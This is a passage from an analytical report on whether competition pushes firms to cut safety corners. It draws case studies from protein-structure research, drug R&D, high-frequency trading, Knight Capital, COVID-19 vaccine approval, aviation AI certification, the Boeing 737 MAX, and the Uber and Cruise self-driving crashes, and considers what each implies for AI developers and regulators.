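Larger proteins tend to have worse scores, so Hill and Stein adjusted for size to check whether important proteins are harder to solve. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also can't be explained only by careless scientists choosing important projects, because the same lead scientist did worse work on high-potential proteins than on others. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

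The most informative comparison is with structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make later discoveries easier. They publish papers on only about 20 percent of their structures, against more than 80 percent for other laboratories, so they have less to lose if somebody else is first. If the difficulty of high-potential proteins explained the whole pattern, quality should fall as steeply with potential in the consortia as in other laboratories.

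The consortia and other laboratories did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but as potential rose, quality fell less steeply at the consortia. The consortia also spent slightly longer on high-potential structures, while other laboratories spent less time on them. From the difference between these patterns, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens a high-potential project by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They compare patterns rather than overall speed because the consortia are more than a year faster overall, partly because they often skip writing a paper.

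Some decline in quality remained within the consortia. The figure of 0.4 is too low if this is because their scientists care a little about being first, and about right if it is because important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Hill and Stein regard it as a conservative lower bound.

Structures that ended up in a race reached the archive about five months sooner than others, but their quality was not measurably lower, which fits Hill and Stein's account less well. They attribute this to a poor measure of competition, since scientists react to the rivals they fear, many of whom turn out not to exist. They therefore used the fact that human proteins, which have more medical uses, are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. That small rise in competition was associated with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. The method works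 only if competition is the sole reason human proteins differ in quality. Nobody can prove that, but human proteins in the sample were, if anything, slightly simpler than the rest.

Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, randomly asking each to imagine a project on which another team was either almost certainly working or almost certainly not. The 309 who completed the survey expected to take 11 months with a rival and 17 months without one. Difficulty can't explain this difference, because the scenarios were assigned at random. Their answers about quality differed much less. With a rival, a score based on six kinds of checking was 3.4 percent lower, and willingness to repeat key experiments or run extra ones was 5 to 10 percent lower. These are stated intentions from about a tenth of the people contacted, and some respondents may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners.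 In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from cell biology to social psychology, a likely rival shortened the expected time in every field and lowered the quality score in ten of eleven estimates.

### Who pays for rushed work

A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but drug designers need a better one. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a commonly cited threshold for sharpness, and about 45 percent miss one for fit. The race therefore harms people who took no part in it.

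Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, which Hill and Stein measured by replacing each structure with the best version anyone deposited afterwards. These improvements took an average of 4.1 years and were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new experiment. In their example, a scientist could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a worse one in six months. A second team must then spend a full year to reach the quality the first could have achieved, so the field spends eighteen months on work that could have taken twelve.

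Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about this cost widen the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. Hill and Stein offer these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their calculation treats all the repeats it counts as results of racing, though scientists would probably have made some of them anyway as methods improved.

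Priority has lasting value in this field, quality takes time, and rivals are close on the most important projects. Some of the harm falls on outsiders, and the first team doesn't have to pay for the second experiment. The answers to the first five questions therefore suggest that both a race and an externality are likely. The answer to the sixth does not, because the archive can score a structure objectively as soon as it arrives, but competition still lowered quality.

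Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to finish. Hill and Stein's model supports this custom. Several teams are useful while nobody knows whether a protein will crystallise, but once one team has succeeded, a second adds little except pressure. The custom collapsed as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarce. Some journals have since tried to reduce the reward for publishing first by promising to judge a paper the same way even if a rival has just published the same result. Hill and Stein do not call for less competition in science generally, because competition also makes people work harder.

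The researchers who studied protein structures expect competition to have similar effects wherever people agree on which projects are valuable, losing carries a real penalty, and quality comes from steady work. The first two conditions could hold for AI companies that are all trying to build the same capability. The third is less certain because, although a few more weeks of testing will find more faults, a reliable way to prevent them may require a discovery that extra weeks don't guarantee. A bad protein structure is also easier to correct than many accidents, since another team can replace it. The study is good evidence that fear of a rival makes skilled people hurry and that hurried work is worse, but it doesn't show how much a company would rush when its product could hurt someone.

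### Drug companies that did not follow their rivals

Economists have often cited the drug industry as a model case of racing. In theory, if the first company to find a drug takes the whole market, each company has to raise its research spending when its rivals do, and they all spend more than they would if they decided together. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, looked for signs of this in more than 17 years of internal records from ten major drug companies.

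The records were unusually detailed, with spending and results for each research programme. Researchers could therefore test whether a company spent more on heart drugs when its rivals did. A company's total budget might not show this, because a cut in cancer research could offset the increase.

There was little sign that companies changed their spending in response to each other. Spending on the same kind of programme was only very weakly correlated between companies, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for scientific opportunity. For example, a discovery about blood pressure might make heart research more promising and lead two companies to increase their budgets without either responding to the other. Changes in spending were not correlated either. Earlier studies had looked for such links with less detailed data.

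A company's past spending on a programme was a much better guide to what it would spend next, and differences between companies persisted. Cockburn and Henderson suggest that changing a research programme quickly is costly. A company that has hired a team of specialists cannot double it or break it up each time a competitor acts.

Drug companies were more productive when their rivals' research was going well, whereas in a winner-take-all race, one company's success leaves less for the others to find. Cockburn and Henderson interpret this as evidence that knowledge spreads between companies. If so, a company may benefit somewhat from a rival's success.

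Cockburn and Henderson do not claim that drug companies ignore each other. Race models can produce so many patterns of spending that uncorrelated budgets don't rule out strategic spending, and the results are evidence mainly against the most extreme kind of race. They had no measure of the research's value to society, so they couldn't tell whether the industry spent too much or too little on it. Their data cover the search for promising compounds but not the later clinical trials, where competition may work differently. Four drug companies helped fund the study.

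Of the six questions, the study mainly helps answer how valuable it is to be first and whether rivals are really racing. Companies can compete in the same market and watch each other closely without matching each other's spending. The study provides almost no evidence about safety, because Cockburn and Henderson measured money and discoveries, and a regulator still has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

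The method applies to AI better than the result does. If several AI companies increase their spending in the same year, they may be racing, or they may all be responding to cheaper chips or a better training technique. To tell these apart, an economist would need each company's spending on each project, not just its announced total budget, and a measure of the technical opportunity the companies shared. Knowledge may spread between AI companies too, but they may not respond as slowly as the drug companies did. That depends on how quickly a company can move people and computers from one project to another.

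### A race created by a trading rule

High-speed traders race hundreds of times a day for profits that the stock exchange's rules create. Most exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time in the order they arrive. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that this rule rewards speed even when every trader has the same information.

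Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for 100 pence, and public news then makes it worth 103. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer at the same instant that nine other traders send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer has a one in ten chance of being first, and otherwise loses 3 pence to the trader who is. Dealers know this will keep happening, so they charge everybody a little more to trade. Each of the ten also has a reason to buy a faster connection. One firm built a nearly straight cable between Chicago and the New York area, at an estimated cost of $300 million, to take about 3 milliseconds off the round trip.

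Opportunities to profit from speed persisted despite all this investment. Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two securities that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved, a trader could profit until the other caught up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so traders had to be much faster, but the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same.

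Such races are hard to count because ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeeded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this by using the messages that traders send to the exchange, which include the losers' failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. According to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the sample was 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, covering shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized companies on the London Stock Exchange.

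Trading firms raced about once a minute in the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues found that races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and that six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a 0.5 basis point tax on trading, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets. That figure is much less certain than the count of races in London, because it extrapolates from a few weeks of data on one exchange to markets with different rules and traders.

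### Why auctions would remove the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. Each exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at one price that balances supply and demand. Orders that arrive in the same interval would count as simultaneous.

In the example above, the dealer would usually have time to cancel the offer before the auction. Even if the dealer missed the deadline, the nine buyers would all know that the share was worth 103 pence, and they would bid against each other until the price was close to 103. The profit that used to go to the fastest trader would stay with the dealer, who could then afford to charge investors less.

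Speed would still matter if news arrived just before an auction closed. With auctions every tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths. That is one ten-thousandth of the interval, so there would be little reason to pay for another cable.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that ended these races would lower investors' trading costs by 17 percent. This is a forecast based on trading under the existing rules. No trader can make the change alone, because anyone who waits under continuous trading loses the race. The exchange or its regulator would have to set a common rule, and exchanges that sell fast connections may prefer to keep the race.

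In high-speed trading, a lead of a few millionths of a second wins one small prize and is then worthless, but another race starts about a minute later. Frequent prizes can sustain a race even when none of them gives the first mover a lasting advantage. Rivals are also extremely close, and the races raise trading costs for ordinary investors who take no part in them. The studies found waste in the form of expensive equipment and higher trading costs, but they do not show that traders cut safety to go faster, so there is no clear evidence of a race to the bottom.

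No exchange can declare all AI models released in the same month equally early, and customers decide for themselves how much being first matters. Some AI prizes do come from rules, though, and the people who write those rules could change them. For example, a government that awards a contract to the first company with a working system gives companies a reason to hurry. If it took bids until a fixed date and judged them on reliability, it would remove much of that reason, at least for that contract.

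### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

High-speed trading can also go wrong, and when it did at the American broker Knight Capital, the firm itself bore the largest part of the cost. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for orders from small investors. Knight had prepared software to take part from the first day, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of its eight servers. Orders reaching that server activated an old function that Knight no longer used, which kept sending orders to the market after the original orders had been filled.

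The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. A few days later, a group of investors rescued it in exchange for most of the company, leaving existing shareholders with a small part of what they had owned. The commission's $12 million penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss.

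Knight's orders also moved the prices of dozens of shares, and some outside investors traded at prices that made no sense. But most of the cost fell on Knight, because its software was trading on the firm's own account. On the fourth and fifth questions, then, the harm to outsiders was limited, and Knight lost money in the market almost at once.

Competition's contribution is less clear. Knight had a reason to hurry, because the exchange had received permission for the programme only about a month earlier and a broker that missed the opening risked losing business to others. But a firm with no rivals could also have forgotten to update a server. The speed of trading had a clearer effect, since it made a small mistake ruinous before the staff understood what was happening.

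Knight had every financial reason to prevent the failure and did not. Financial incentives help only if a firm can recognise the danger in time, and they may also be weaker for AI developers. Knight bore the loss because it owned the shares its software had bought. A company that sells access to an AI model does not usually own the money, records or equipment that its customers let the model control. If the model made a similar error, the customers or the people who dealt with them would bear the loss first, and would have to recover it from the developer through a contract or a court.

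## COVID-19 vaccines: competition under mandatory approval

Knight Capital could switch on its software without anyone's permission, but a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the vaccine works and is safe enough. This is an example of mandatory approval, which means that a regulator must accept evidence of safety before anyone may legally sell or use a product. In 2020 the requirement came under extreme pressure because COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, many companies were close to a vaccine, and governments had promised them billions of dollars.

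### Many rivals and a shared prize

The first American trials in humans began in March 2020. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which supported six vaccines and aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. By that month, all of them except the one from Sanofi and GSK had reached phase 3, the large final trial.

| Developer | Start of main US or international phase 3 trial | Approximate size | US emergency authorisation |
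|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | July 2020 | 44,000 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | July 2020 | 30,000 | 18 December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | August 2020 | 32,000 | none |
| Johnson & Johnson | September 2020 | 44,000 | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | December 2020 | 30,000 | July 2022 |

Half of Pfizer's volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither they nor the researchers observing them knew which. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, a review of the technology, reports 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Since the groups were the same size, these counts mean the vaccine prevented 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of the expected cases. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17–4 in favour, and the agency authorised the vaccine a day later, three weeks after the companies applied, as Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine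 for emergency use*.

Moderna's vaccine was authorised a week after Pfizer's, and the company lost little by the delay. AJMC's *FDA Agrees to EUA for COVID-19 Vaccine From Pfizer, BioNTech* (2020) reports that on the day of Pfizer's authorisation, the US government announced it was buying another 100 million doses from Moderna. Governments had ordered from several companies because nobody knew which vaccines would work, and no factory could supply everyone. Companies therefore stood to gain enormously from having a working vaccine, but much less from being first. This makes the case a weaker test of mandatory approval than it looks, because they had less to gain by compromising safety than they would in a winner-take-all race. Much of the hurry came from the pandemic itself and from politicians.

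### Where the speed came from

Vaccines usually take a decade or more to develop. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the six companies had generally followed the normal process, with some adaptations. They saved much of the time by waiting less. One company said that it reviewed phase 2 data for three weeks before starting phase 3, instead of its usual six months. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing its phase 1 trial, but after checking safety and antibody response in a small group. The companies also drew on experience with earlier vaccines that used the same basic technology.

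Companies also started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, when they might still have had to discard every dose. Few companies would take that risk with only their own money. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines worldwide cost $79.4 billion. Public and non-profit funders invested $13.2 billion, advance purchase agreements provided $42.7 billion, and companies invested $14.1 billion. The first two sources covered about four-fifths of the cost excluding delivery.

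Most of the speed came from spending more money, but some came from gathering less evidence. At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the studies in parallel. One told GAO that it had no time to look for the lowest effective dose and might be giving people more than they needed. However, the phase 3 trials had tens of thousands of volunteers, compared with the usual several hundred to several thousand. The disease was also so common that the trials recorded enough cases for a clear answer within months.

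The biggest concession was on how long volunteers were followed before authorisation. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), a later report on Pfizer's trial, reports that no data beyond two months existed when regulators first authorised the vaccine. Doctors therefore did not know how long protection would last, and it later declined gradually. Early authorisation also made long-term data harder to collect, because volunteers in the placebo groups could now ask for the vaccine, which ended the long-term comparison.

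### Two months of follow-up

US law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if it "may be effective" and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This standard is looser than the one for a normal licence. The agency had already used this power that year for hydroxychloroquine, an authorisation it revoked in June, and for blood plasma from recovered patients. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described both decisions as controversial. President Trump kept saying that a vaccine could be ready before the November election, and many people feared that the FDA would yield to pressure again.

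On 8 September, in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, the chief executives of nine competing companies promised to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 study that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. As RAPS pointed out, they did not promise to wait until the study was over, and Pfizer and Moderna later applied while their trials were still running. The pledge had no penalties and mostly committed the companies to what they expected the FDA to demand anyway. It still made political sense for rivals to sign it together, because a bad vaccine from one company could have put people off all the others.

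The FDA published its own terms on 6 October, asking for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), who ran the FDA office that reviews vaccines, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and two months leaves some time to investigate them. Follow-up of that length also shows whether protection disappears as soon as the initial antibody response fades. A normal licence generally requires six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months for its own emergency listing. Krause and Gruber conceded that some arguments favoured longer follow-up, since some of the vaccines used technologies that no licensed vaccine had used.

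Newspapers had reported that the White House was blocking the FDA's terms, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020). The FDA first included its advice in briefing papers for a committee meeting, then released the full guidance hours later. Besides two months of follow-up, it asked for safety data on "well over 3,000" vaccinated people and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. The follow-up rule alone made authorisation before the election unlikely. Pfizer gave its doses three weeks apart, so even someone who joined on the trial's first day, 27 July, would not reach two months after the second dose until mid-October, and most volunteers joined later.

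Once these terms were public, a company gained nothing by submitting only two weeks of data. In the two-company game at the start of this report, each company had to guess whether its rival would be careful. Under mandatory approval that guess hardly matters, because a careless company cannot sell its product whatever its rival does. Companies can still race to recruit volunteers, build factories and analyse results, but none can get ahead by cutting safety testing below the minimum required of them all. Anyone can still lobby to lower that minimum, which is why the argument in October was between the FDA and the White House rather than between Pfizer and Moderna.

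### Who could make the companies pay

In March 2020 the US health secretary used a 2005 law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, to shield companies from almost all claims over COVID-19 vaccines, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The threat of lawsuits therefore had little effect on how developers behaved. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation fund instead. Companies were protected only for vaccines that the FDA had approved, authorised for emergency use or cleared for trials.

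Ordinary customers could put little pressure on the companies either, because they received the vaccine free and could not judge it themselves. The companies did care about their reputations, and not all their caution was due to the FDA. DW's *COVID vaccine producers pledge to stick to normal rules* (2020) reported that AstraZeneca suspended a trial in September because of "a potentially unexplained illness" in one participant. But liability, informed buyers and regulation are what normally make companies internalise the harm from an unsafe product. Here the law had removed almost all liability and individual buyers were badly informed, so the pressure to make a safe vaccine had to come mostly from regulation.

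The externality here was also unusual in being mostly positive. A bad vaccine mainly endangers the people who take it, while a good one also slows the spread of the disease, which protects people who never take it. Benjamin and colleagues valued the first year's benefits at between $6.43 trillion and $64.3 trillion, depending on the method. Even the lower figure is about 80 times the cost. A company can charge for only a small part of these benefits, so without public money it would have had too little reason to hurry.

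### The same race in Russia and China

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after trials in 76 people and before its phase 3 trial had begun. The name recalled the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, ahead of the United States. China's military approved a vaccine from CanSino for its own use in June. In July, the Chinese government began offering selected groups, such as health workers, other vaccines that were still in phase 3 trials, mostly abroad.

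Developers in all three countries faced the same disease and wanted to be early, but vaccines reached people outside trials sooner where the state required less evidence. This supports the view that the American standard, and not only companies' good sense, prevented early release. Other differences between the countries complicate the comparison, though. A Russian state institute developed Sputnik V and a ministry registered it, so the developer and the regulator answered to the same government. That government also cared about prestige in a way that Moderna's shareholders may not have.

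Interim results published in February 2021 put the efficacy of Sputnik V, the vaccine Russia had registered, at 91.6 percent. But nobody could have known that in August, and early trials are a poor guide to efficacy. A vaccine from the German company CureVac produced antibodies in its first volunteers but was only 48.2 percent effective in its late-stage trial, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*, a review of the candidates. A country that had registered it on the early evidence would have given millions of people a much less effective vaccine than its neighbours had.

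Russia's haste also didn't lower the American standard. The FDA published its two-month rule eight weeks after Russia registered Sputnik V. This counts against the idea that regulators must copy a laxer rival, though one case can't show that they never do.

### Harms that no trial could have found

Some harms appeared only after rollout. The earliest was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Americans received their first doses on 14 December 2020. In January, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's, figures that GAO cites. More than 70 percent of the cases began within 15 minutes, so clinics could observe people after vaccination and treat those who reacted.

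In rare cases, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused blood clots combined with a low platelet count. US agencies paused its use on 13 April 2021, about six and a half weeks after authorisation, because of six cases among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning, and in 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another vaccine. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to identify. The FDA added a warning to the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in June 2021, about six months into the rollout. Most cases were in young men, who had largely been scheduled for vaccination later in the rollout.

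The trials missed these harms because they had far too few volunteers, not because their follow-up was shortened. At 11.1 cases per million doses, one expects a single case of anaphylaxis in about 90,000 doses, and Pfizer's trial gave roughly 43,000. Following the same volunteers for longer would not have helped, because anaphylaxis occurs within minutes of a dose and myocarditis tends to appear within days. A system for reporting injuries and the power to stop using a vaccine protected the public.

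### What waiting cost

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates, using a model of the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, an average of 1.2 million a month. This average is only a rough guide to how many deaths a month's delay would have caused. Doses were scarce at first, and factories would have kept producing them during the delay, which could have made the toll lower, but a later start could also have left people unprotected in the next wave.

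The two-month rule probably caused much less delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, when it had the follow-up data. The FDA then took three weeks, and Britain's regulator, which had started its review earlier, authorised the vaccine nine days before the FDA did. Requiring the usual six months of follow-up would have added about four months in the middle of a deadly winter. People tend to blame regulators for the harms they let through and not for the deaths that happen while they deliberate, so a permanent approval system can easily become too slow. That was probably less of a risk in 2020, because the deaths were on the news every night.

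### Would approval work without an agreed endpoint?

An obvious objection to applying any of this to AI is that vaccine trials have an agreed endpoint, the outcome researchers count to decide whether a product works, while many AI risks do not.

Agreement on the standard was less complete than it now appears. When the FDA's advisers met on 22 October, Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative, objected that most of the trials counted COVID-19 of any severity instead of focusing on serious illness. RAPS reported that he also asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" The FDA still settled on a standard within months, for a disease nobody had heard of a year earlier. So the lack of an agreed test for an AI system today does not prove that a regulator could never set one.

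But a regulator can't make a harm easy to measure. COVID-19 was common, appeared within weeks and could be confirmed by a laboratory, so 170 infections were enough to establish that Pfizer's vaccine worked. An AI system that reads medical scans could face a similar trial, because its mistakes are frequent enough to count. Nobody can count catastrophes that haven't happened yet, so a regulator would have to accept a substitute measure, such as a model's behaviour in tests. A promising substitute can be misleading, as CureVac's antibody results were. If no substitute is good enough, the regulator has to either approve systems without adequate evidence that they are safe or ban them.

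Two other differences between vaccines and AI are at least as serious. The first people to suffer anaphylaxis were individuals in clinics, and their cases served as a warning for everyone else. Regulators can't rely on such warnings if the first AI accident could be a disaster for millions. A vaccine dose from the summer of 2021 was also essentially the same product that volunteers had received a year before, so the trial evidence still applied. AI companies replace or update their models several times a year, and each time a regulator would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

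## Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft makers, like vaccine companies, need a regulator's approval to sell a product, and their customers are airlines that compete for thin profits. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt, a doctoral student in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, found little sign that this competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI carelessly.

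### An industry waiting for rules

In *Research summary*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gupta (2020) reports that Hunt interviewed practitioners for the study and examined how aviation companies already used automation. The companies used it to predict when parts would need maintenance, plan routes and support decisions, but did not let it take full control of a flight. Hunt's preliminary findings suggested that military aviation was even more cautious.

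Gupta reports several reasons for this restraint. After a crash, a manufacturer can be fined, lose contracts and have a damaged reputation for years. A crash also makes travellers nervous about flying with any airline, so the industry discourages companies from competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it. Certification is also so slow that an investment in new automation takes years to pay off.

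In an article for Fortune (2020), Hunt himself put more weight on the lack of rules. Engineers certify conventional aircraft software by analysing every possible input and output, which they can't do for a machine learning model that may react differently to tiny changes in its input. One air traffic controller at Heathrow wanted AI to report when a plane had cleared the runway, but could find no requirement specifying how to prove the system safe. Boeing and Airbus knew that new rules were coming, and most companies did not want to invest heavily in a product that those rules might exclude.

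This makes the study weaker evidence than it first appears. Companies that cannot yet sell a product have little reason to race, so Hunt may have found little racing because the race had not started, rather than because good habits had restrained it. His interviewees also worked in an industry proud of its safety record.

Regulators have moved slowly since. PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of drones, gliders and other nearby aircraft, was submitted for American approval in December 2021 (Future Transport News, *Behind the Scenes*). Its makers expected approval by early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*), but in June 2025 AIN (2025) gave the end of that year as the likely date. An official at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later suggested early 2026 for an AI traffic-detection system (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation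 on artificial intelligence concept paper*). That is more than four years after the PilotEye application, even though PilotEye only advises the pilot.

General rules are taking just as long. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments by September 2026. The proposed regulations cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA (2026) has also drafted guidance on more advanced automation, which might operate with the human elsewhere or absent. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set up a joint committee in 2019 and were aiming to publish guidelines on machine learning in aircraft in June 2026. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described certification as the obstacle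 to using AI in any safety-critical role.

Aviation is unusual on the sixth question because new capabilities cannot get ahead of the rules. Aircraft cannot use them in flight until the rules exist. If a system like PilotEye works, this delay has left pilots without a useful warning for years.

### The 737 MAX

Aviation's approval system had already failed with conventional software. In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of a rival jet. The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 189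 and 157 people.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) in the US Congress concluded that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo had jeopardised safety. For example, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its 737 pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present the MCAS software as a minor change, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

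Mandatory approval failed to stop this, partly because Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes this arrangement as nearly universal among manufacturers. The House Transportation Committee also found that the FAA had decided in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors recommended otherwise. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" at Boeing among the other causes, which matters because a regulator that depends on the company for its information can approve something it doesn't understand.

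Competition contributed to the crashes, but they are not clear evidence of a race to the bottom. Nobody has shown that Airbus lowered its own standards in response. The committee's report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, identifies several causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

Hunt published his study after both crashes and, in Gupta's account, used the backlash to explain why companies were so cautious. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing knew before 2018 how badly a crash could damage an aircraft maker, but it still made the mistakes. As with Knight Capital, the threat of a huge penalty did not prevent failure when the people in charge did not recognise the danger or did not pass on what they knew.

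MCAS became more powerful during development, and the FAA's specialists did not fully understand the change. Congress responded with a law that requires the agency to check at several points during certification whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. FAA's *N 8110.120* sets out an interim policy under that law.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Self-driving cars face a much lower barrier in the United States. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and each state decides who may operate driverless cars on its roads, so companies can choose where to test.

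Uber did so in December 2016. California had revoked the registrations of 16 of its test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, so Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which did not require one and whose governor welcomed them. Uber thought it was in a race. An engineer who led its self-driving programme for a time told the chief executive in a message that second place was the first loser. The message later became evidence in a trade-secrets case brought by Waymo, Google's former self-driving project.

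On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) describes the first findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's system detected Herzberg six seconds before impact but did not identify her as a person. It determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber had set emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. The car was going 43 mph when it detected her and 39 mph when it hit her.

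At 43 mph a car travels about 25 metres in 1.3 seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop on a dry road if the brakes respond at once. Emergency braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the speed of impact. METRO Magazine reported that Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car. This is a clear example of safety conflicting with other goals, because a car that brakes for every doubtful object gives an uncomfortable ride and is hard to test.

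The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. According to Laing, a Detroit News reporter, the board also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and doing too little to keep them attentive while the car drove itself. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* adds that the board assigned some responsibility to Herzberg and to regulators. The board blamed Uber's safety culture but did not establish that the company would have been more careful without rivals.

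Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and Arizona suspended the company's tests. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale nine months after the crash. In 2020 it handed its self-driving division to a start-up called Aurora, along with a $400 million investment.

### What Cruise left out

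Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was competing with Waymo in San Francisco in 2023 and preparing to operate in several other cities. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met officials. They played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging at the end, and a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. The company told journalists only about the first collision. On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed that Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations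 nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to California's transport regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Together they came to about 0.02 percent of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt far more, because it closed Cruise's most important market while Waymo kept operating. A regulator that can stop a company from operating can therefore penalize carelessness heavily even when the law sets low fines.

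### Did the careless companies lose because of their crashes?

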